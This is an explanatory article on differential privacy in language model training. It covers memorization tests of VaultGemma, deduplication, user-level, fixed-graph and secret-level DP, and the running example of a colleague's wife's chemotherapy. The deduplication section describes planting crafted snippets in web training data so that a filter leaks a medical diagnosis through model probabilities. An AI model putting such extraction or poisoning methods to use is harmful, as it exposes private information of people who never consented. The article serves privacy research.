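To test the finished model for memorization, Google drew about a million samples uniformly across the sources in the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and compared its output with the next 50. A match was exact if all 50 tokens agreed and approximate if the output differed by at most 10%. Google found no matches of either kind, whereas every Gemma model trained without DP showed some memorization. On the model card, Google presents this as strong confirmation that the training method works. Finding no matches in a million random draws suggests a true rate below about three in a million for text drawn this way.

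Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, object that a uniform sample consists mostly of text that probably occurs once, which models almost never memorize. They used a public benchmark of passages from the Pile, a large open collection of training text. Each passage had 100 tokens and appeared at least five times in the Pile, and its first half had only one continuation there. They also excluded passages whose second half was repetitive or already contained in the first. This left 14,460 passages, and they asked several models to complete them:

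| Model | Trained with DP | Exact matches | Matches within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | Yes | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | No | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | No | 13.6% | 21.2% |

With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma's exact-match rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's rose to 13.6%. When the researchers asked for 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still completed 4.3% of the passages exactly.

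Diwan and colleagues conclude that DP reduced memorization by about 30% but did not eliminate it. The 30% figure comes from comparing VaultGemma with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data but has twice as many parameters, and larger models memorize more. Llama 3.2 1B is the right size but was trained on different data. VaultGemma had the lowest memorization rate, but neither comparison cleanly isolates the effect of DP.

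The result also does not contradict the guarantee, as Diwan and colleagues acknowledge. They chose frequent text, which a guarantee for single sequences protects least. If every passage had occurred in seven sequences and nobody could have guessed its second half, the group privacy bound would allow the model to complete, on average, fewer than one of the 14,460 passages. The model completed about 1,100. If Google's guarantee is correct, nearly all of the completed passages either occurred in more than seven sequences or were predictable from other text.

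Both explanations are plausible. One of the completed passages contains a hash, a string of random-looking characters that identifies a file. Nobody could guess the hash, but it is part of a standard line of code that many websites use to load a software library. Another passage is a template that Apple's programming tools insert into new apps. Neither is anyone's private information. A model may produce such text because it has seen it thousands of times, or partly because it has seen many variants.

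The researchers also looked for personal details directly. They filled six templates, such as "Email address of {name} is", with ten common first names and ran 200 prompts. Two outputs contained details that matched real people. One gave a council employee's full name and employer, and an email address that exists.

Diwan and colleagues do not treat this as calibrated evidence of memorization. Google has not released the training data, so they could not check whether it contained these details or the 14,460 passages. Combining a common first name and surname with a large employer's usual address format will sometimes produce a real person's email address by chance, and the researchers report no baseline for how often this happens.

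Dreben argues that both headline numbers can be right because one measures how often the model recites a typical piece of its training data, and the other measures how often it recites text chosen because models tend to recite it. Similar disagreements have arisen over models without DP. Developers often insert artificial test strings, called canaries, into the training data and report that their models memorize little, while other researchers extract a good deal of text from comparable models. According to *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, the results differ because extraction finds the strings that a model is most likely to memorize, and developers' canaries are not necessarily such strings.

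### Deleting the duplicates first

The obvious remedy is deduplication, which means removing repeated text before training. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) recommends it even when training with a strong DP guarantee, because exact copies and near-copies can have a large combined effect on the model. A common method deletes any run of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere in the data. Another compares whole documents and drops those that share most of their short word sequences with another document.

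Deduplication reduces memorization. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) compares models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained without DP on the same web data before and after deduplication. For sequences that originally occurred fewer than 35 times, removing exact duplicates lowered the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2%. For sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, deduplication made no difference. This is probably because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes misses some copies, and because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate.

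Maya's sentence about Priya's chemotherapy is only about ten tokens long, so a filter that looks for runs of 50 tokens would leave all three copies in place. It would also miss the secret if Tom repeated it to someone else in almost entirely different words, such as "Maya's wife has cancer". Some developers use embeddings to remove documents with similar meanings, but this would not help if Tom's sentence were in a long email about something else.

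Even small changes can defeat the usual filters while hardly affecting what a model learns. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each. They inserted ten versions of each passage into a book, the original and nine variants, and fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books, without DP. They then tested how well an attacker could tell these passages from new ones, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no mistakes:

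| Versions of the passage in the book | Attacker's score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten identical copies | 0.90 |
| Original and nine variants, 4 tokens changed in each | 0.87 |
| Original and nine variants, 32 tokens changed in each | 0.68 |

Shilov and colleagues could get variants of the passage past a filter for repeated runs of 50 tokens by spreading four changes evenly over the text. They also found that almost 30% of the repeated sequences in the Pile had at least one near-copy with at most four changed tokens. Anyone who counts only exact copies will therefore often choose too small a k for group privacy.

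Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested whether a language model can still complete a passage after a developer removes every exact copy from the training data (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025). They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, collected 50-token passages that each model could complete word for word from the first 25 tokens, and deleted these passages from the data. New models trained from scratch on the remaining data could still complete about 40% of the deleted passages. When a stricter filter also removed partial matches, the new models could complete about 1%.

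Liu and colleagues looked for the reasons and found near-copies and shorter fragments that the filter had missed. They also found passages that a model could work out, such as counting sequences. Much of what models memorize is boilerplate. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, a model with public training data. Many of the passages it memorized were software licences and similar text.

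These leftovers arose by accident, but Liu and colleagues also produced the effect on purpose. They fine-tuned a model on texts constructed so that none shared a long enough run of words with a target passage to count as containing it. In some cases, the texts consisted of short overlapping fragments of the target. The model could then complete the target, even though the target was not in its training data by the usual definition. A DP guarantee has the same problem, because removing one record, or even every exact copy of it, can leave a dataset from which a model still learns the same words.

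### Deduplication before private training

Deduplication can also invalidate the reported epsilon. Whether a filter keeps a record depends on the other records, so adding one record to the original data can change many records in the training set. The privacy proof for DP-SGD covers a change in only one record.

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) demonstrates this with photographs. The researchers picked one target image and added 256 altered versions of it, each similar to the target but not to the others. If the target was in the original data, the filter treated the altered versions as duplicates and removed them. If the target was absent, they all stayed. The attacker therefore only had to find out whether the model had trained on the altered versions, which is much easier than detecting a single image. From the attack's success, the researchers calculated how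 large the true epsilon must be at minimum:

| Epsilon according to the DP-SGD proof | True epsilon of the whole process |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 7.5 |
| 1.5 | at least 17 |
| 3 | at least 22 |

The proof and the code were correct, but the proof starts from the filtered dataset, and the people whose data the developer collected are in the unfiltered one.

The researchers describe a similar attack on text. Suppose the data contain a medical form whose wording the attacker knows, except for the diagnosis. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker publishes snippets that contain overlapping parts of the form, placed between two unusual phrases. If a guess is right, the filter removes the overlapping text, which leaves the two phrases side by side. The attacker later checks which pair of phrases the trained model assigns the highest probability. Both attacks require planting text or images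 in the training data, which is feasible when a developer collects data from the open web. The researchers still recommend deduplication, because leaving the duplicates in is usually much worse for privacy.

Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, showed that a developer can include such a filter in the privacy proof. A proof using plain group privacy would have to assume that one record could change the whole dataset. Hu and colleagues instead measure how many other records the filter could remove or change because of one record, and how large those changes could be. When these effects are small, the overall guarantee is only slightly weaker than the one for training alone. To keep them small in deduplication, someone has to limit how many near-copies a record can have, because web data have no natural limit.

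Google filtered VaultGemma's training data, partly to remove certain personal information. The guarantee applies to the sequences that remained after filtering, sampling and packing, so it does not cover anything the filters might reveal.

### What happens to rare facts

DP-SGD does not distinguish between private and public facts, so the noise that hides Priya's diagnosis also hides the length of a minor river if only one page mentions it. Google's own benchmarks suggest that this matters. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, VaultGemma scored 68%, compared with 77% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without DP. On TriviaQA, which tests recall of specific facts, VaultGemma scored 11% and Gemma 3 1B scored 40%.

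A model that has not learned a fact may also make one up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, asked several models to write Wikipedia articles from their titles. A program split each article into single claims and checked them against the real article. The average share of correct claims was as follows:

| Topic of the articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
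|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI products and models | 43.2% | 49.4% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Science | 39.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Random selection | 22.0% | 28.7% | 26.6% | 17.6% |

VaultGemma did no better on the science articles than GPT-2 XL, which dates from 2019, before the articles were written. This comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the memorization test, since the models differ in size or training recipe as well as in DP. The scoring program also often disagreed with human raters about whether the source supported a claim.

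A second experiment by Ramesh and colleagues avoids the first of these problems. They fine-tuned the same model, GPT-J 6B, on Wikipedia articles with and without DP, using sequences of 512 tokens as the privacy unit. On the AI articles, the share of correct claims was 32.9% before fine-tuning. It rose to 37.7% after fine-tuning without DP and to 33.8% with DP at an epsilon of 16, but fell to 31.6% at an epsilon of 8, so at the stricter setting the model seems to have learned little or nothing about the new topics. Human raters also found more unsupported claims in the DP model's output. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

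Researchers tested how often a fact must recur for a model to learn it by training GPT-2, a small language model, on facts about the capitals of fictional places. Training lasted 15 rounds, and each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times per round. Without differential privacy, the model learned even the facts that appeared once per round. At an epsilon of 30, it needed 60 repetitions per round to learn a fact. At an epsilon of 13 and below, it learned none of them, even those it had seen 900 times.

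The group privacy formula gives no protection to a fact with that many copies, yet this model did not learn it. VaultGemma, with a much lower epsilon of 2, did learn some frequently repeated passages. Scale probably explains the difference. VaultGemma's noise is small compared with a batch of half a million sequences, and 13 trillion tokens can contain the same line of code many thousands of times. How many copies it takes before a model begins to repeat a text therefore depends on the batch size, the noise and the rest of the data. Someone whose address appears on 20 websites cannot tell from the reported epsilon whether the model has learned it.

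## Does protecting everything a user wrote protect that user?

A developer can account for repetition by a single user by choosing a larger unit of privacy. Under user-level DP, neighbouring datasets differ in everything that one user contributed, so the guarantee covers all of Maya's emails together at the stated epsilon, whether she mentioned Priya's chemotherapy in one or in forty. But Tom's reply is not part of Maya's contribution, and Priya contributed nothing herself, so the guarantee does not treat everything written about Priya as one unit.

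### Five emails and five hundred

Record-level DP protects people unequally because some write far more than others. Suppose a company trains a model on its staff's emails, counts each email as one record, and proves an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of 10⁻¹⁰. This epsilon is much stricter than VaultGemma's. By the group privacy formula, employees then have very different guarantees for all of their emails together:

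| Emails by one person | Epsilon | Highest belief from even odds, if delta were zero | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52% | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 0.5 | 62% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 50 | 5 | 99.3% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 500 | 50 | over 99.9999% | above 1 |

The author of five emails has good protection, but the author of 500 has none. Tighter accounting would lower the last delta, but an epsilon near 50 would still be useless. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) states that, for simple statistics such as counts, someone with K records can shift the total K times as far as someone with one, so the same protection requires K times the noise. By that rule, the author of 500 emails needs 100 times as much noise as the author of five.

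Real collections are this uneven. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses 240,173 records from the Enron emails. The median sender had two records, the average was 13, and the most prolific had 5,049.

### How to protect a whole user

In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) trained what was, to their knowledge, the first language model with a user-level guarantee. It predicted the next word, as a phone keyboard does. Each typed word counted as a training example, so one user could contribute many thousands. Converting a record-level guarantee to cover all of a user's examples by group privacy would have weakened it far too much. They therefore sampled users and clipped each user's total change to the model.

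With 763,430 users and an epsilon of 4.6, the model predicted the next word correctly 17.5% of the time, about as often as a model trained without DP. Training took roughly 60 times as much computation, mainly because each round used about 5,000 users instead of 100. A stricter epsilon of 2.0 lowered accuracy to 16.3%. McMahan and colleagues calculated that the same training on 100 million users would give an epsilon of 1.2, since each user would take part in a smaller share of the rounds.

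In 2024, two teams working independently applied user-level DP to fine-tuning transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. One was Chua and colleagues. The other was Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*. Both compared two methods:

1. Keep at most k examples from each user and run ordinary DP-SGD on them, clipping the gradient of each example. Then use group privacy to turn the record-level guarantee into one for k examples.
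2. Sample users, average the gradients of up to k examples from each sampled user, and clip that average. The guarantee is then user-level from the start.

Charles and colleagues explain that the second method needs less noise when a user's gradients point in different directions. Suppose no example's gradient is longer than L. If a user's k gradients all point in the same direction, their average can be as long as L. If they point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the average has a length of about L/√k. With 16 examples, that is a quarter of L. The trainer can then lower the clipping threshold, which reduces the noise, so the second method suits users whose texts are varied.

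Either way, someone has to choose k. Ganesh and Charles (2025) explain in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that a k high enough for everyone requires enough noise to hide the heaviest contributor, while a low k means the developer throws away much of the text. For the first method, they found that setting k to the median number of examples per user works well.

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a model with 125 million parameters, on the Enron emails, with each sender as one user. They measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it has not seen:

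| Epsilon per sender | Clipping per email, then group privacy | Clipping per sender |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.3 | 35.1 |
| 1 | 33.5 | 33.4 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 28.5 | 28.3 |
| No noise, ten emails per sender | 19.5 | 18.6 |

Clipping per sender is slightly better, but the choice of method matters much less than the noise. Even at an epsilon of 8, perplexity is about nine points higher than without noise. Lowering the cap from ten emails per sender to two also raised perplexity, from 19.5 to 23.0 under the first method without noise.

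Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on two larger collections, with epsilons from 1 to 64. The first had about 136 million examples from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and the second, CC-News, had 708,241 examples from 8,759 news sites. On Stack Overflow, clipping per user did at least as well as the first method in every setting. On CC-News, it did better in many settings, especially with a small epsilon or a lot of computing power. Fine-tuning with either method improved on the original model.

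These epsilons are useful for comparing methods, but they are not guarantees for real data. For CC-News, Charles and colleagues calculated the noise as if there were ten times as many users as there were. They also used shuffled batches, which the proof does not cover. They disclose both shortcuts and advise against using the second for sensitive data.

Later work has concentrated on which examples to keep and from which users. Practice is still crude. According to *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, practitioners typically keep one random record per user and discard the rest. User-level DP also needs many users. In their 2025 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues put the minimum for fine-tuning a large language model at tens of thousands of units, in this case users, so a company could not use it to train on the emails of 300 employees. They add that some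 methods can give both a strong guarantee for each example and a weaker one for each user.

### Alice's divorce

Brown and colleagues agree that the user is a much better unit to protect than the sentence, but they argue that it is still the wrong unit for conversation. They say a model that preserves privacy reveals a secret only in the right contexts and to the right people. This standard comes from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under that theory, whether it is acceptable to share information depends on whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

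In the paper's main example, Alice texts her friend Bob that she is getting a divorce, and Bob asks about custody of her children. In a separate conversation, Bob tells a third friend, Charlie, about the divorce.

If we delete everything Alice wrote, Bob's question about custody is still there, and a reader can work out what it means. If we delete the whole conversation between Alice and Bob, Bob's message to Charlie still contains the secret. A program that searched for such messages might miss it, because Bob could have written "she" instead of "Alice". User-level DP for Alice compares the training data with and without her own texts. Bob's messages are in both versions, so her guarantee doesn't limit what a model learns from them.

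Email makes this worse, because Tom's reply probably includes a copy of Maya's own sentence about the chemotherapy.

But Bob is also a user, and his guarantee limits what the model learns from his messages. If only Alice and Bob wrote about the divorce, group privacy protects the secret with twice the epsilon of one user. Ponomareva and colleagues give a similar example of a family whose members separately discuss one relative's illness. They write that if five users mention the illness, group privacy still offers some protection, though less than if only one user had mentioned it.

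How much protection remains depends on how easy the secret is to guess. With a user-level epsilon of 1, five users together have an epsilon of 5. Ignoring delta, training on their texts can make any output at most 148 times as likely. A secret ten-digit number chosen at random would still be very unlikely to appear in the output. But a model trained without those texts might complete "Alice is getting a" with "divorce" 1% of the time. Since 148 times 1% is over 100%, this bound places no limit on how often a model trained with them gives that completion.

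For larger groups, even long random strings lose their protection. Brown and colleagues give the example of the Panama Papers, leaked documents about shell companies that more than 300 journalists discussed for over a year before publishing anything. Suppose a developer had trained on the journalists' emails with an epsilon of 0.01 for each journalist, far stricter than any value in the experiments above. For 300 of them together, epsilon would be 3, and an adversary could go from even odds to 95% confidence. With an epsilon of 1 for each journalist, the group's epsilon would be 300. Deduplication might not help, because the emails were different texts about the same subject.

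DP thus protects a secret less the more people write about it. Brown and colleagues deny that widely shared information matters less, and they conclude that one cannot assume a secret has stopped being sensitive, however many people know it. Hundreds of employees may know a company's credit card number, for example, but it is still secret from everyone else.

Other people appear in the data without having written any of it. In the same Enron collection that Chua and colleagues used, Brown and colleagues found an email in which an employee sent a colleague his wife's social security number to arrange insurance. If the dataset is divided by sender, she has no unit of her own, and her husband's unit protects her only if nobody else repeated the number. In a whisper network, where people warn each other about someone outside the group, hundreds of users may write about a person who has no account.

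A "user" may not be one person. Developers usually know only account names or email addresses. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the guarantee for someone with two accounts has roughly twice the stated epsilon, and that several people may share one account. They therefore distinguish the "user-id-level DP" that developers can achieve from "person-level DP", which would require every example to be reliably labeled with each real person associated with it. In the CC-News experiment, a "user" was a news site, so the information about someone who appeared in articles on 50 sites would have been spread across 50 "users".

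Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for the public. They would also consider fine-tuning a model on one person's private text if only that person uses it. Public access to a text is not enough, since people publish leaked emails and strangers' addresses. In one case, someone had put their contact details on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and researchers later extracted those details from a language model.

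This rule would keep Maya's emails out of the training data. It would also exclude most of the text for which developers want DP, such as medical notes and customer chats. Someone would still have to decide whose intention counts. A columnist who writes about Alice's divorce intends the column for the public, but Alice does not want the information to be public. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that separating text meant for the public from everything else remains difficult.

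### What Alice's own data adds

A defender of DP can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that DP guarantees only that Alice's own data will add little to the risk of someone learning her secret. DP allows an insurer to learn about smokers from a medical study, and by the same reasoning, a model that learns about the divorce from Bob has not breached Alice's guarantee. Bob passed on the secret in a message to Charlie that would exist whether or not Alice let anyone train on her texts. Brown and colleagues accept the formal point, writing that DP can protect privacy to the extent that withholding one user's data can.

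This defence works well when a secret appears only in one user's text, such as a private diary or a list of passwords. Brown and colleagues also include a personal search history, which is less clear-cut because people search for other people's names and illnesses. The EU has likewise chosen to protect only the person who typed the query. The defence also works when a messaging company asks Alice whether it may train on texts she sent last year. Bob's messages exist whatever she answers, so with a small epsilon, agreeing adds little to her risk.

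User-level DP works less well for Alice's decision to confide in Bob. It compares the data with and without Alice's messages and leaves everyone else's unchanged, including Bob's question about custody. But Bob asked only because Alice had told him. If she had kept quiet, her message and his question would both be missing, and probably the message to Charlie too. User-level DP does not make that comparison, so a small epsilon is no reason for Alice to think she can safely discuss her divorce on the app.

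The defence fails altogether for Priya. She contributed no text, so the datasets with and without her contribution are identical. The inequality holds with an epsilon of zero for any procedure, even one that prints every email in full. She also had no opportunity to refuse. Brown and colleagues argue that one user cannot properly consent to training on a shared secret, because everyone who holds it would have to agree.

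The developer's role also differs from Bob's. Bob told one friend about Alice's divorce, whereas a model could reveal it to any stranger who asks, and only because the developer trained it on Bob's messages. The developer is responsible for that additional disclosure, whoever wrote the message, even though the defender is right that gossip is a separate harm from training on Alice's texts. The comparison with the smoking study doesn't help the defender here, since a language model can be useful without information about Alice's divorce.

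### Emails that belong to several people

*It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of the problem by letting one example belong to several users. An email can belong to its sender and all its recipients. Maya's unit then includes Tom's reply, and Alice's unit includes Bob's question about custody.

They write the dataset as a list of pairs,

D = ((x₁, e₁), (x₂, e₂), …, (x_m, e_m))

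where x_i is the text of email i and e_i is the set of people to whom it belongs. The sets e₁ to e_m form a map of who appears in which email. Two datasets are neighbours if they have the same map and there is one user u such that

x_i = x′_i whenever u is not in e_i

The texts of u's emails may differ in any way, and all other texts are the same. Ganesh and colleagues call this fixed-graph DP. They suggest that a company could tell each user that someone with access to the model would learn nearly the same things even if every email that user ever sent or received had contained completely different text.

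Clipping per user no longer works, because an email between Maya and Tom belongs to both, so its gradient counts toward each of them. The trainer instead selects a subset in which nobody appears in more than k emails, runs ordinary DP-SGD on it, and applies group privacy for k examples.

When each email has one owner, the trainer can choose the subset by picking k emails for each person. With several owners, finding the largest possible subset is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Ganesh and colleagues use a simple approximation: they sort the emails by number of people, fewest first, then go through the list once and keep each email unless someone in it has already reached the limit of k.

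Four people, A to D, exchange five emails: A–B, B–D, B–C, C–D and A–B–C. The limit is two emails per person. The program keeps A–B and B–D, which brings B to the limit. It then skips B–C, keeps C–D and skips A–B–C, so three of the five emails remain.

Ganesh and colleagues tested the method on abstracts from the preprint site arXiv, each of which belonged to all of the paper's authors. Of about 1.7 million abstracts available for training, the method kept the following:

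| Limit per author | Abstracts kept | Share | Largest possible subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 370,019 | 22% | 374,663 |
| 3 | 475,831 | 28% | 482,128 |

The simple method comes within about 1.3% of the best possible result, so nearly all of the loss comes from the limit itself. The method also takes papers with few authors first, which skews the selection. To measure the effect, Ganesh and colleagues fine-tuned a very small language model once on the selected abstracts and once on a random subset of the same size, with the same noise. The selected abstracts gave worse results, by about as much as dividing epsilon by 1.4 or more would, for example from 8 to below 5.7.

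The researchers tried to correct the imbalance by including more papers with many authors, but this left fewer abstracts overall. For every epsilon they tested, from 4 to 64, the largest dataset gave the best model. Even repeating abstracts by authors who had not reached their limit helped, because a larger dataset needs less noise. As in the 2024 experiments, the epsilons serve only to compare methods, because the researchers calculated the noise for larger batches than they used.

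For a company's emails, the same procedure would probably discard most announcements to all staff. They come last in the order, and it excludes any announcement with even one recipient who has reached the limit.

Two later papers deal with practical obstacles. Going through the examples one by one is too slow for very large datasets, so Cohen-Addad, Epasto and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy*, split the work among many computers. In each round, the program nominates examples on behalf of every user who is still below the contribution limit, and it keeps an example if all of its users have nominated it. *Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (2026) presents a way to draw random batches for a variant of DP-SGD in which the noise of one step partly cancels the noise of earlier ones. The method also works for examples with several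 users.

Fixed-graph DP does not protect the map. Neighbouring datasets have the same sets e_i, so if Alice exchanged 40 emails with a divorce lawyer, the guarantee covers only what they wrote, and the fact that they exchanged those emails is assumed to be public. Ganesh and colleagues advise keeping the map confidential in practice. They also consider a stronger definition, node privacy, in which neighbouring datasets differ by one person and all of that person's emails.

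The example with four people shows why node privacy is hard to achieve. If we remove D and both of D's emails, B has room for another email, and the program keeps B–C, which D neither sent nor received. One person's presence can therefore change which of other people's emails the model trains on, much as a single record can change what a deduplication filter removes. Ganesh and colleagues think a realistic attack exploiting this is quite unlikely, because their program selects emails without reading them. They leave open whether such an attack is realistic and whether anyone can achieve node privacy with similar accuracy.

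The map does not include Priya. The method also does not cover Bob's message to Charlie, which belongs to them and not to Alice. Brown and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that a unit containing every conversation Alice took part in would still miss that message.

A developer could try to protect Priya too by assigning each email to everyone it mentions. The definition allows any map from emails to people, but a program would have to recognise Priya in "my wife" or "she". The map would then depend on the emails' contents, and since fixed-graph DP treats the map as public, it would not protect the fact that an email is about Priya. To cover every message about her illness, whoever wrote it, the unit of protection would have to be the secret itself. Brown and colleagues call this the ideal, but they doubt that anyone can define where a secret begins and ends.

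## Can the protected unit be the secret itself?

Under secret-level DP, two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in the examples that contain one particular secret. Altering every occurrence of that secret must barely change the output of training. If the secret is Priya's illness, a single epsilon covers every example that contains it, including Maya's emails, Tom's reply and Maya's request for leave. A secret that occurs in forty emails needs more noise than a secret in one, but the stated epsilon holds for both.

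Protecting the secret itself would be ideal for text, because Priya cares about the fact of her illness and not about a sequence of 1,024 tokens. But a developer who wants secret-level DP needs a list of all the secrets and has to say where each one begins and ends. DP was designed to work without this kind of information, so a hospital that protects whole rows of a table doesn't have to decide which columns are sensitive.

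The boundaries are hard to draw even in Maya's short thread. If the altered version replaces "chemotherapy" with "a new job", Tom's "I'm so sorry" and his question about a cancer hospital no longer fit, so a reader could still guess that something is wrong. The altered version has to change those sentences too, and perhaps the minutes of Thursday's meeting, which record that Maya was away for family reasons.

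### Marking the sensitive words

*Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021) uses a policy function, a program that marks each token of a record as sensitive or not. Neighbouring datasets differ only in the sensitive tokens of one record. If the function marks digits as sensitive, "My ID is 123" and "My ID is 456" are neighbours, but "Hello there" and "Hi there" are not, so the trainer does not have to hide the difference between the greetings.

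The researchers trained recurrent networks, an older kind of language model that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far. They used ordinary training for unmarked tokens and DP-SGD for marked ones. They also clipped the summary and added noise to it after a marked token, since it would otherwise carry the secret into the next ordinary step.

On Wikipedia articles with all digits marked as sensitive, perplexity was 61 without DP. At an epsilon of about 4.9, it was 306 with ordinary DP-SGD and 160 with selective DP. Digits made up only 2.8% of the tokens. In simulated customer service chats, where 18.3% of the tokens were sensitive, selective DP lowered perplexity much less, from 11.8 to 10.4. Shi and colleagues treat the two methods' epsilons as comparable, but the epsilon for ordinary DP-SGD covers every word of a record, while the one for selective DP covers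 only the digits, so part of the gain comes from protecting less.

A broader policy function narrows this difference. In a further test with GPT-2, the researchers marked all names, dates and similar entities, then added the subjects, objects and pronouns of every sentence, about a third of all tokens. Perplexity was 22.6 with the narrow marking and 25.6 with the broad one, compared with 27.1 for ordinary DP. In "Priya starts chemotherapy", the narrow marking would probably catch only "Priya", while the broad one would also catch "chemotherapy". But since neighbouring datasets differ in only one record, a secret that appears in many records still needs group privacy.

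*User-Entity Differential Privacy in Learning Natural Language Models* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this repetition. Its neighbouring datasets differ in one user and one sensitive entity, a word or phrase such as a name or place. One dataset lacks everything the user wrote and every sentence, by anyone, that contains the entity. If Maya is the user and "Priya" is the entity, this removes Maya's emails and Tom's question about Northfield. It would leave a colleague's remark that "Maya's wife has cancer", which doesn't contain the name.

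The researchers found the entities with spaCy, a standard software library, which caught over 94% of what crowd workers had marked as sensitive. To cover the rest, they treated every sentence without a detected entity as a separate entity. They say this covers all cases of misidentification, but it protects only one such sentence at a time. If the software misses "Priya" in ten sentences, these count as ten units, and group privacy multiplies epsilon by ten.

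Lai and colleagues report that, on a collection of news text, their method reached a lower perplexity than user-level DP at the same epsilon. This is surprising because their formal definition also counts two datasets as neighbours if they differ in only one user, so their guarantee includes user-level DP. If the proof is right, their algorithm is also a better way to achieve user-level DP than the established one, but that result would need independent confirmation.

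### A list, a map and a rule

The most explicit attempt is *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025). Its example is a trading company that trains a code completion model on its own code for all its employees. The model must not reveal the trading algorithms that some teams keep secret from others. Ganesh and colleagues consider secret-level DP stricter than necessary here, because the company owns the data and trains the model itself, and may prefer a better model to a very strong guarantee.

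Their definition requires three inputs from the developer besides the dataset:

1. A list of secrets.
2. A map that states which secrets each example contains.
3. A rule for each secret that decides whether two versions of an example differ only in that secret.

For Priya's illness, the rule might allow any change to "Priya starts chemotherapy" but none to "I can't come on Thursday". Two datasets differ only in secret j if the examples without the secret are identical and the examples with it differ only in ways the rule allows. The list and the map are the same in both datasets, so the definition treats as public which examples contain a secret, much as fixed-graph DP treats as public who appears in which email.

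The guarantee limits how well an adversary can reconstruct a secret. The adversary starts with several candidate datasets that differ only in secret j, and assigns each a probability of at most p. After seeing the trained model, the adversary's probability of picking the right one must be at most r. The company can choose a different p and r for each secret, so a trading algorithm can get more protection than a file of routine utilities.

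To achieve this, the researchers limit the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the models that training could produce from any two candidates. They prove that the guarantee holds if this divergence is at most

μ = r · ln(r/p) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

In their experiments, p is one in ten billion and r is at most one in a thousand, which gives a μ of at most 0.015. At these values, the method protects more than the definition requires. The definition alone would let the adversary's chance grow ten-million-fold, and it doesn't cover someone who has already narrowed the secret down to two possibilities, such as whether Priya is ill. The limit on divergence covers that person too. Putting p = 0.5 and μ = 0.015 into the same formula gives an r of about 59%, so an adversary who starts at even odds gains fairly little.

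Frequent secrets need more noise, and the noise affects the whole model. Ganesh and colleagues therefore use examples with frequent secrets less often. They give each example i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which fast methods exist:

maximise the sum of all w_i, such that for each secret j, the weights of the examples containing j add up to at most c · μ_j

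Here μ_j is the divergence limit for secret j, and the constant c sets how strict the caps are. Suppose 40 emails mention a planned merger and the cap for this secret is 10. The program might give each of these emails a weight of 0.25, so training uses them a quarter as often as emails without secrets. The trainer then adds the least noise that meets the target for every secret.

The researchers tested this on scientific abstracts. They ranked all words by how many abstracts contained them and treated the words ranked 50,001 to 150,000, which each appeared in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts, as secrets. Compared with DP-SGD on all the data, the weighting cut the necessary noise by a factor of about 8 and lowered the model's error on new text by about 7.5%. Without any noise, the weighting would have made the model slightly worse, because it discards many examples. As in other experiments of this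 kind, the researchers calculated the noise as if they had ten times as much data. They also set the rule to allow any change to an example that contains the secret, so they did not test what a narrower rule would gain.

A program can find these artificial secrets by searching for a word. Real secrets are harder to find, and Ganesh and colleagues call specifying the three inputs "perhaps the most challenging part" of using their definition. For code, they suggest following the links between files. If a secret algorithm is in one library, other libraries that import it may contain the secret too, and the history of changes shows who worked on it. They tested no such method, because nobody can publish a dataset of real business secrets.

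Their argument for a weaker guarantee also depends on the owner of the secret choosing how much protection it gets. A trading company that picks too large an r for its algorithm suffers the loss itself. But if Maya's employer picks r for the illness of Maya's wife, Priya, it accepts a risk on Priya's behalf.

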